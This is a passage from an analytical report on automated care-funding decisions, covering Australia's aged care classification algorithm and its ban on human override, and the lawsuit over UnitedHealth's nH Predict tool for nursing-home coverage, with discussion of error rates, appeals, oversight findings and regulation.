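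The department argues that section 81-10 does not need to mention overrides because it sets out the criteria for each level, and the Act obliges the delegate to follow them. If a client meets the criteria for level 3, the delegate has no power to choose level 4, just as a pensions official cannot lower the pension age for someone who seems older than they are. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that assessors had no authority under current law to replace the result. So the manual appears to have described the law correctly. Whoever wrote the Rules had already decided to remove human discretion, and Scarr's account suggests that some of the parliamentarians who checked those Rules did not notice.

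Officials were still working on the question less than two weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025, two of them had agreed on a short summary of the delegate's powers, but on 19 October a colleague wrote that some draft instructions, which came with a list of example scenarios, "still run into the authority issue". *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a public petition, says released emails show that the department warned the minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override. If that is right, the minister knew about the restriction before it affected anyone and could have delayed it.

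The delegate also differs from a pensions official because anyone can look up the pension age, but the full classification algorithm is not in the Aged Care Rules. The Rules contain its first two layers but omit the regression equations in the third. A delegate could therefore read all the Rules and still be unable to work out why a client with several compounding factors got level 3, even though the delegate is accountable for the decision in the sense that their name is on it.

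The delegate can correct mistakes in the assessment. If it wrongly records that a client can climb stairs, for example, the delegate may ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. The government changed how these corrections work in June 2026. They are a useful safeguard, but they do not help a client whose answers are all correct and whose level is still too low. They can also tempt an assessor who is sure that a client needs level 4, but may not say so openly, to go back to the questionnaire and describe her as a little more disabled than she is. An honest override with a written reason would leave a better record.

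The arrangement almost completely separates knowledge of the client from control over the result. The assessor has seen the client's home but cannot set the level, and the delegate, who is legally the decision-maker, must accept the calculation. The people who chose the criteria and weights can change them, but they never meet the client.

Assessors have also taken some of the blame. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, accused the department of missing the point by holding assessors responsible when the tool gave an inappropriate result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department can fairly blame assessors for the answers they enter, since the result depends on them and some low levels must come from poor interviews. But blaming assessors for the level itself would make them a moral crumple zone, because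 the department had forbidden them to correct it.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The "more than 22,000 assessments" come from a three-month pilot study that began in April 2023. Assessors used an early version of the IAT with older people and completed 22,002 assessments. The department wanted the data mainly to build the classification system, but also to estimate the new programme's cost.

It then hired Taylor Fry, an Australian firm of actuaries and data analysts, to review the data. The firm looked at whether the data were complete, whether the instruments measured what they should and gave the same result when repeated, and whether the people in the trial had higher or lower needs than average. It did not review the model the department was building from the data.

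The reviewers found that assessors had completed three instruments for fewer than 3% of participants: the Revised Urinary Incontinence Scale, the Revised Faecal Incontinence Scale and the Geriatric Depression Scale. They thought the likely reason was that few participants met the criteria for these tests. That may be so, and a low rate is not a fault if the other 97% did not need them. But 3% of 22,002 participants is 660 people, or about 80 per level if spread evenly over the eight funding levels. That is a small number from which to estimate how much, say, severe incontinence combined with depression adds to someone's need for care. The rate also depends on the screening questions. A man too embarrassed to tell a stranger that he leaks urine may never reach the incontinence scale, and his record will look the same as that of a man without the problem.

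Assessors very rarely used two of the cognitive assessments in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. One was the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, developed for Aboriginal people. Two years later, the department told its staff what to say if asked whether assessors could override the algorithm for First Nations clients. They were to answer no and suggest using the culturally appropriate instruments in the tool. The department was therefore offering, as protection, an instrument that assessors had often left out when it was collecting the data.

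Mobility data were uneven too. Assessors used the de Morton Mobility Index almost exclusively in the more comprehensive assessments. For people who had the simpler kind, the department had to rely on other answers about how well they moved.

The most important part of the review is the limits Taylor Fry put on its own opinion. It judged the data for the use the department expected in 2024–25, when the classification system would run alongside existing funding assessments and would not set anyone's funding directly. The reviewers added that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without financial consequences, and that the possibility of a human making the final funding decision was an important consideration in their opinion. They wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and they urged the department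 not to rely on their opinion alone.

The review therefore supports using the trial data to build a classification system, but not the ban on overrides, which nobody asked the reviewers about. The department later told worried assessors that the algorithm rests on 22,000 assessments, treating evidence for the classification system as if it also justified the ban. That many records can help to estimate weights accurately, but they cannot show that the resulting level is right for a particular client, or that an experienced assessor who disagrees with it is wrong.

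The department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout, according to Aged Care Guide's report of a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials about spending. This is compatible with the 2023 pilot, which tested the questions. The department also did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override, according to the same report.

### How errors in several instruments combine

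Every instrument sometimes gives a wrong score, even when a skilled assessor uses it. An article in Aged Care Insite argues that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines their scores.

Suppose that each instrument puts a person in the right category 95% of the time. This figure is invented, and real instruments differ. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one instrument makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. For someone who completes all 11, the chance that at least one score is wrong is

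1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

For someone who completes only four instruments, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. So even when each instrument is quite accurate, using several can produce a faulty record for a large share of clients.

However, a faulty record does not always lead to a wrong funding level, because the levels are broad and many small errors will leave a person at the same one. If only one wrong score in four changed the level, and no two errors cancelled out, the chance of a wrong level with 11 instruments would fall from 43% to about 13%. Some errors do cancel out. A test that overstates a woman's difficulty with walking may offset one that understates her confusion.

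The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Many older people play down their difficulties in front of a visitor. Others are having a good day, or have a daughter who answers for them and does not know how bad the nights are. Each of these affects several instruments at once and in the same direction. In the extreme case, all 11 scores are wrong for the same 5% of people, so the chance of a faulty record is only 5%, far below the 43% calculated by assuming independence. But those people's errors do not cancel out. If each of their scores were one point too low and the tool simply added the points, the total would be 11 points too low. With 11 independent errors of about one point each, some up and some down, the total would typically be off by about 3.3 points (the square root of 11).

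Independent errors would therefore produce many slightly wrong records, while shared errors would produce fewer but much worse ones. Shared errors are the stronger reason to allow an override. An assessor who sees unwashed dishes, bruises and a confused man who insists he is managing well has the information the scores lack.

None of this shows that assessors would do better than the algorithm if they set the level themselves. They work from the same interview, and experts disagree with each other, as the article in Aged Care Insite acknowledges. Finding out would require comparing both with a measure of what clients needed. The article reports that no studies have examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. It also warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, especially for people with cognitive,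 safety or complex care needs, though there are no studies that could settle this.

### Complaints and reviews

Clients and their organisations have nevertheless reported many results that look wrong. The industry body Ageing Australia had more than 150 examples by July 2026, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. MND Australia, an organisation for people with motor neurone disease, argued in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone would miss the main problem, the algorithm itself. Motor neurone disease can take away a person's ability to walk, swallow and breathe within a few years, so a level of support that fits on the day of the assessment may soon be far too low. QOSHE's *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (2026) notes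 that even an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it.

The petitioner describes the case of their own partner, who has a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. Under the previous programme, the partner was on level 3 of four. After a reassessment, the algorithm put the partner on level 3 of eight, which the petitioner describes as a fraction of the earlier support. The couple could not cover the difference from a pension of $900 a fortnight, so they gave up the physiotherapy.

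These cases show that the system can produce results that clients and clinicians find hard to defend, but they cannot show how often. People with adequate funding do not write to Ageing Australia. The figures on formal reviews have the same weakness. A client who disagrees with a level can ask the department in writing to reconsider, within 28 days of receiving the decision. The Aged Care Guide lists these outcomes:

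| Outcome of the request for review | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed the result in 132 of the 224 cases they decided on the merits, or 59%. That is close to the 62% of reconsidered budgets that Idaho's reviewers raised, and should be read with the same caution. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some people may have obtained a correction or a new assessment in the meantime, while others may have become too ill to continue, or died.

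It is also unclear how much a reviewer can help a client whose answers are accurate. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it binds delegates, they can correct the algorithm's inputs and run it again, but must accept the result. The reviews would then have the same weakness as the appeals in Arkansas, which left the formula unchanged.

### The Ombudsman's report and the department's reply

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it and described human oversight, transparency and review as essential to protecting older people (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

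The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. One reason was that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Another was that public information did not adequately explain how assessment answers led to a result.

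The Ombudsman also found that the department had complied with neither of two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission. Robodebt was an unlawful government scheme that used averaged income figures to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

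The first of these failures is hard to excuse because the department's emails show it knew that outside scrutiny was possible. On 19 October 2025, before the launch, an official considered this recommendation and wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm, "as it is not a black box model". The official added that it was as transparent as the algorithm that sets funding for residential care, whose regression equations are not in the Rules either. The department did not arrange outside scrutiny before the algorithm began to set people's funding. It published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months into the programme and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a client's result.

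The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. This does not really contradict the official's email. Someone who has the equations can understand the algorithm, because it contains nothing like the learned behaviour that Matthias had in mind when he wrote about responsibility gaps. Clients, assessors and delegates could not see how it worked because the department had not given them the equations.

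Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, compares the algorithm to Robodebt because assessors cannot depart from it even when they disagree with it. The comparison is fair with respect to the lack of human judgement and published rules, but it goes too far if it suggests that the results are unlawful. The Ombudsman found that the law itself gives assessors no power to intervene, which is why the main remedy proposed was new legislation.

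The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The finding of unreasonable administration was about the lack of an explanation and of a way to correct errors. It would stand even if the algorithm were right 99% of the time, because people in the remaining 1% would still have no remedy. The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) had asserted in July that the algorithm underfunds people in general, but the Ombudsman's report does not prove this.

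In reply, the department pointed to the 22,000 trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The 200,000 assessments are better evidence because they are more recent and more numerous. They could even have provided the missing test, though using them to revise the algorithm is not itself that test. If human delegates were still setting funding that year, as planned in 2023, the department could have compared their decisions with the algorithm's results for the same clients and examined the largest differences.

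The department's other defence is that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Arkansas made the same argument about consistency, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses here. As for money, if assessors could raise levels freely, many would do so out of sympathy or under pressure from families, and the programme would either cost more or serve fewer people. The people who lost out would be those still in the queue, whom no assessor was looking at. The petition cites a television investigation by Four Corners which found that in 2024–25, before the algorithm arrived, more than 4,800 people died while waiting for care that assessors had agreed they needed.

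A limited budget is a reason to control total spending, but the government can do that without forbidding overrides. It can change the amount attached to each level or the number of places it releases. It can also audit overrides and question an assessor who raises every client by two levels. A limited budget does not justify giving less to a person with greater needs because the equations fit their condition badly. Such an error matters more when money is short, since the same dollars would do more good elsewhere.

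### Attempts to restore the override

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore assessors' power to overrule the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The government had by then started a "rapid review" of how the priority algorithm worked, but the review did not cover human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026).

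The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's care needs or priority. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock became co-sponsors, and the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could use the power only to correct results that are too low. That protects clients, but it also makes the department's worry about cost somewhat more credible, because no override would free up money for someone else.

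On the morning of the vote, the minister promised an alternative, a new form of human oversight for contested decisions that the department would develop over the Australian winter (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The Greens complained that it would cover only "outlier" cases, and the opposition said that only legislation could guarantee a human review. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition's author says that the government is blocking it there. When the Ombudsman reported in late October, the bill had not become law and assessors still had no authority to replace a result.

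The Ombudsman recommended amending the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Delegates would then have the power that section 78 appears to give them. The department only "noted" the recommendation and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

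The most important difference between these proposals is who has to notice the error. With an override, the assessor who visited the client can act at once, even if the client never complains. A review helps clients who know it exists, understand that their level is wrong and have the energy to argue, or who have a relative to do so for them. People with dementia who live alone are the least likely to meet those conditions, and the instruments may also underestimate their needs.

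Another drawback of an "exceptional circumstances" test is that it suits clients with rare combinations of problems that the algorithm's designers could not have foreseen, but is much less suited to a fault that affects everyone with a fairly common condition. The missing diabetes codes in Arkansas were such a fault, and each client they affected looked ordinary. To find faults like this, someone has to examine the algorithm itself. The government has announced an independent review of both the classification and the priority mechanisms, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The officials who run the new route may therefore have to start deciding which cases are exceptional before anyone has measured how often the algorithm is wrong in ordinary ones.

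## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: predicted length of stay and the end of nursing-home coverage

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care after a hospital stay. Its owner, naviHealth, belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth Group and uses it in managing the care of people in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. In Australia, the official who sets a client's funding must accept the algorithm's result. At naviHealth, a doctor decides whether a patient's cover should end, and on paper the doctor is free to ignore the prediction. Patients and bereaved families have sued UnitedHealth because they believe the prediction made the decision anyway. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet ruled on who is right.

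### How Medicare Advantage pays for a nursing-home stay

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the federal government. In 2023 these plans covered 30.8 million people, about half of those eligible, according to KFF figures in the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more of it when members use less care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), Congress designed the programme partly to reduce spending, because private plans could control costs better than the government.

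Medicare covers a nursing-home stay only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient. Someone who needs physiotherapy twice a week does not qualify, nor does someone who could have daily sessions at home. Coverage can therefore depend on the patient's home as well as their condition. Frank Perry, one of the plaintiffs, left a nursing home before he had relearned to climb stairs. He could not get up to his apartment and had to stay in a hotel, according to the complaint.

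An insurer can apply this test before the patient arrives, which is called prior authorisation, or during the stay. When it decides to stop paying, the patient gets a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage giving the date coverage ends. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, got hers two days before that date.

The patient can then appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can restore coverage. If that fails, the patient can ask the same organization to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. The early steps usually take days, but a hospital executive quoted in the complaint said the whole process could last two and a half years. Patients who stay in the nursing home during the appeals risk having to pay for it themselves. Carol Clemens's nursing home charged her about $372 a day.

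### From patient data to a notice of non-coverage

naviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year for $2.5 billion. For a patient already in a nursing home, the process has seven steps. The details of the patient data and the size of the database come from the plaintiffs, and the rest comes from UnitedHealth.

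1. nH Predict takes in information about the patient, including diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.
2. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million earlier patients.
3. It produces a report that estimates the length of stay, the amount of therapy, the likely improvement, the help the patient will need afterwards and the risk of a return to hospital.
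4. A care coordinator, who is a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the report to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies for cover.
5. On each of those dates, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators cannot refuse cover.
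6. The medical director, a physician, reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and decides.
7. If the medical director decides against the patient, a notice of non-coverage follows, and the patient may appeal.

About 1,500 coordinators work on continued stays, while naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in all. The coordinators therefore sort most of the cases, and a doctor sees only the ones they refer.

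Even on UnitedHealth's own account, the prediction can affect who loses coverage, because it helps determine when coverage is reviewed. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but nH Predict gives one 14 days and the other 24. If the coordinator schedules reviews around those dates, the first patient will face a decision about ten days sooner, and may face several more before the second patient has had one. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who went through three would have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of wrongly losing it. The timing of reviews could have this effect even if the doctors never saw the prediction.

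UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments in any case. These points limit the effect but don't rule it out. Its size would depend on how closely coordinators follow the predicted dates.

### Did the prediction displace the doctors?

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets for keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. For this they rely on reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for STAT, a health news outlet. The plaintiffs also say that patients rarely stay more than 14 days before denials begin, and that staff refused to show patients and doctors the nH Predict reports because the reports were proprietary.

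A 1% target would leave very little room for judgement. If a coordinator had 100 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, the margin would be 17 days out of a total of 1,700. A single patient with an infected wound could use all of it, unless other patients left early. If the target applied to each patient separately, the margin would be about four hours.

UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. According to declarations it has filed, only medical directors make adverse decisions, and they assess each patient individually without relying on the tool. The company also says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations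 about targets and discipline.

UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It objected to producing the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators cannot deny anything. But a coordinator under pressure to shorten stays could refer more patients to a medical director, and do so sooner. The doctor might then end coverage for more people than if the coordinator had felt free to wait, even while judging each case honestly. If the doctor did see the predicted date, automation bias might also lead them to give it too much weight.

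The evidence on both sides is still thin. The plaintiffs make several of their allegations "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but cannot yet prove them, and UnitedHealth's description of its process comes from declarations by its own side. The coordinators' targets and reviews, if they exist in the form STAT described, would do more to settle the question than the allegations or the declarations.

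### What happened to Gene Lokken

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, his health declined in hospital and he entered a nursing home as a hospice resident, weak and in constant pain. After a month he began to improve. In late June his orthopaedic doctor replaced his splint with a removable boot and said he could start putting weight on the leg.

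UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July to 20 July and then stopped, saying further days in the nursing home were "not medically necessary". He had been in physical therapy for about two and a half weeks. The family appealed, and a letter of 1 August rejected the appeal because he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. The plaintiffs say his therapist's notes recorded "Paralysis/Weakness". His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for him to stay in the home until he died in July 2023.

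UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was a member of one of its plans, that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July, that it covered him until 20 July, and that he appealed. It denies that it failed to review his records and that its decision went against his therapist's recommendation. The company says it does not know enough to admit or deny the claims about how well he was recovering and what his family paid.

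Even if the plaintiffs are right about Lokken's condition, the complaint gives no nH Predict forecast for him, so it does not show that his cover ended on or near a predicted date. If his plan followed Medicare's usual 100-day limit and counted from 1 July, he had at most 80 covered days left, which would have cost about $32,000 to $37,000 at the rate his family paid. His family would have had to pay the rest of the year's bills anyway, unless more therapy would have got him home.

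Other plaintiffs describe different harms. Jackie Martin died three days after going home. Clemens fell at home three days after leaving a nursing home and was soon in hospital with a brain bleed. UnitedHealth disputes that its decisions forced these patients to leave, and the timing alone cannot prove that a longer stay would have saved them.

Kell's case shows how little an appeal may achieve. She could not walk, because surgeons had fixed her leg with a metal frame and pins. The review organisation restored her cover on 27 September 2023, but by her account UnitedHealth had issued a second denial the day before and sent another notice on 5 October. This time the organisation sided with UnitedHealth, and she paid about $10,000 herself. She says that after each denial she asked for the name of the doctor who had made the decision, and that UnitedHealth refused to give it. UnitedHealth says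 it lacks the information to admit or deny that she asked. The company also says a physician made the decision. If she is right, she had no way to ask that physician for reasons.

### What a "90% error rate" would mean

In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (September 2026), Potter responded to social media posts that presented the case as breaking news about an AI with a 90% error rate. That figure is an allegation in the complaint. The plaintiffs believe that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, either within the company or by an administrative law judge, and they treat this as nH Predict's error rate. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the number seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

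The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That number comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, whose members are mostly under 65. Among Medicare Advantage members, KFF found that about one in ten denied requests for prior authorisation led to an appeal in 2022, and that insurers overturned roughly four in five of the appealed denials.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them and win 90, so the reversal rate is 90%. Nobody has re-examined the other 900, and the error rate for all 1,000 also depends on how many of those were wrong.

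| Share of the 900 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials among all 1,000 | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9% |
| 20% | 270 | 27% |
| 50% | 540 | 54% |
| 90% | 900 | 90% |
| All | 990 | 99% |

At the plaintiffs' appeal rate of 0.2%, only two of the 1,000 patients would appeal. A lower appeal rate leaves more denials unreviewed, so even if both patients won, the true error rate could be anything from 0.2% to 100%.

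Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests the unappealed denials were wrong less often. But illness and dementia stop people from appealing, and those patients may have needed the care most. Martin, for example, did not appeal. Without knowing which effect is larger, no one can say whether the 90% is too high.

A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was wrong. The nursing home may have sent better records, or the insurer may have decided the case was not worth fighting. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up or agrees to pay when a patient reaches an administrative law judge. If so, a judge may never have examined those denials. Independent reviewers have often agreed with UnitedHealth. Clemens lost all three appeals for which the complaint gives a result. UnitedHealth says Perry won one appeal in May 2023 and lost two more over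 a notice issued two days later.

Even a correct error rate for denials would not measure nH Predict's accuracy, because the software also makes predictions for patients who are never denied coverage, and a doctor may refuse coverage for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Measuring the model's accuracy would require comparing predicted stays with the stays patients needed. Actual stays are a poor substitute, because a patient whose insurer stops paying on day 14 may go home that day and make a 14-day prediction look correct.

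A 90% reversal rate would still matter for responsibility, because an insurer that lost nine in ten appeals would know that something was wrong with many of its first decisions. If it never checked a sample of the denials that nobody appealed, not knowing how many of them were wrong would be a poor excuse.

Independent doctors could do such a check without much difficulty by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not the patient had appealed. With 300 cases, they could estimate the share of denials that were wrong to within about six percentage points. UnitedHealth has offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of class members, though it did so to limit how many employees it had to identify.

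### What the Senate investigation found

The clearest public evidence that UnitedHealth's behaviour changed is *Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing homes alone, the denial rate in 2022 was nine times the rate in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order* (2026), cites the report as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

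The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but in 2019 UnitedHealth took on a review company with its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have increased denials. UnitedHealth points out that the Senate staff also examined other tools, including a model for authorising requests automatically and a proposed machine-learning tool for flagging likely appeals. The overall figures also include types of hospital for which the company says it never used nH Predict, and they cover requests to start care, whereas Lokken lost cover during a stay. The report is therefore strong evidence that UnitedHealth became much more willing to refuse post-acute care, but weaker evidence that the predictions caused the change.

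The proposed tool for flagging appeals could let an insurer take more care with the cases of patients who are likely to appeal and less with everyone else's. The insurer's reversal rate would then fall without its decisions getting any better for patients who don't appeal.

### Why the contract claims survived

UnitedHealth customers and the estates of deceased customers filed the lawsuit in November 2023, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's note on the case. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act overrides much of the state law that would otherwise apply to Medicare Advantage plans. The dismissed claims would have required him to decide whether patients were entitled to more benefits or whether clinical decisions were reasonable.

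Tunheim let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. Both depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents. The Evidence of Coverage, which sets out what a plan includes, told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. A court can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on anyone's right to Medicare benefits. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

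This makes the remaining case narrower than the public argument about it. UnitedHealth may have broken its promise if software ended a patient's coverage, even if the patient was well enough to go home, but there may be no breach if a doctor ended it after a hasty and mistaken review. The coordinators' role is also open to dispute, since a nurse who works for naviHealth could well count as clinical services staff. The plaintiffs have a case because UnitedHealth made this promise in writing, and other insurers could try to avoid such claims by writing vaguer documents.

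### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which documents and names UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth wanted to focus on whether nH Predict replaced doctors after July 2019. Elkins ordered it to produce its policies on nursing-home claims going back to 2017, because comparing the two periods could show what changed when the tool was introduced.

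| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions; the names of those involved | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on expected savings | Figures on the value, revenue and profits of its businesses generally |
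| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary documents for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations into its use of other algorithms |
| Denials | Names of the coordinators and medical directors involved in decisions about 300 class members | Names for the whole proposed class, which would run to thousands of employees |

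The plaintiffs can therefore learn what managers wanted from nH Predict and how they treated staff who departed from it. Elkins was not persuaded that the data and code were relevant to a contract claim, and without them the plaintiffs will find it much harder to test whether the predictions were accurate. In Idaho, by contrast, the formula's reliability was central to the constitutional claim, and the judge examined the records behind it.

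The AI Review Board's papers may show whether anyone compared nH Predict's predictions with results, which may help establish who could have known of a problem. UnitedHealth was in a much better position to make that comparison than any of the parties in Arkansas, where the state, the software vendor and the algorithm's designer each held part of the knowledge. UnitedHealth owns the company that built nH Predict, employs the people who use it and has the records of denials and appeals.

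UnitedHealth missed the original deadline of 30 March. Its lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The plaintiffs agreed to the delay in return for more time to prepare their experts.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth has denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. A judge must first certify this group as a class, which had not happened when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer on 4 September 2026. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' certification motion and an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may change because, at a hearing on 1 September, Elkins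 extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The argument about class certification will overlap with the main dispute. UnitedHealth says the claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances", which fits its account that doctors consider each patient separately. The plaintiffs say one system drove the denials, so a court can decide the central question once for all of them. If the plaintiffs lose this argument, families will have to sue separately, often over amounts too small to pay for a long case against a large insurer.

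The two sides also disagree about what the plaintiffs lost. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance, since they would have paid less for a plan that let software replace the promised review. Alternatively, they propose measuring their loss by the harm from the broken contract terms. UnitedHealth answered the overpayment theory with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company raised this defence more than a year too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September.

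The choice of measure could greatly affect how much someone like Kell recovers. She says she paid $130 a month for her plan, while UnitedHealth says her premium was zero. If UnitedHealth is right, a refund of excess premiums might give her little or nothing, although the denial cost her about $10,000.

Several plaintiffs have died, so even if the lawsuit succeeds, the money will come too late to pay for the care they wanted. Lokken and Martin were already dead when the amended complaint appeared in April 2024. Perry and Clemens have since been replaced in the case by their estates, and in July 2026 the lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate.

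### Rules on human review of insurers' denials

Federal rules on Medicare Advantage became stricter after Lokken lost his cover. In April 2023 CMS, which runs Medicare, issued a rule that applied to cover from January 2024. It requires plans to follow traditional Medicare's criteria for nursing-home care, and lets them add their own only where Medicare's are not fully established. Plans must consider each patient's medical history, clinical notes and doctors' recommendations. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. CMS still accepted cost control, and UnitedHealth Group quotes the rule's description of utilisation management as an important way to "reduce inappropriate utilization".

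In February 2024 CMS issued guidance that applies to tools like nH Predict. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone. Before the plan sends a notice ending coverage, someone must reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the coverage criteria. Under this guidance, a patient who still needs daily skilled therapy in a nursing home on day 14 of a predicted 14-day stay keeps their coverage.

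California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. The software must also consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. That last condition is directly relevant to a system that compares a patient with past patients, although an insurer could satisfy it by adding the patient's own records to the comparison.

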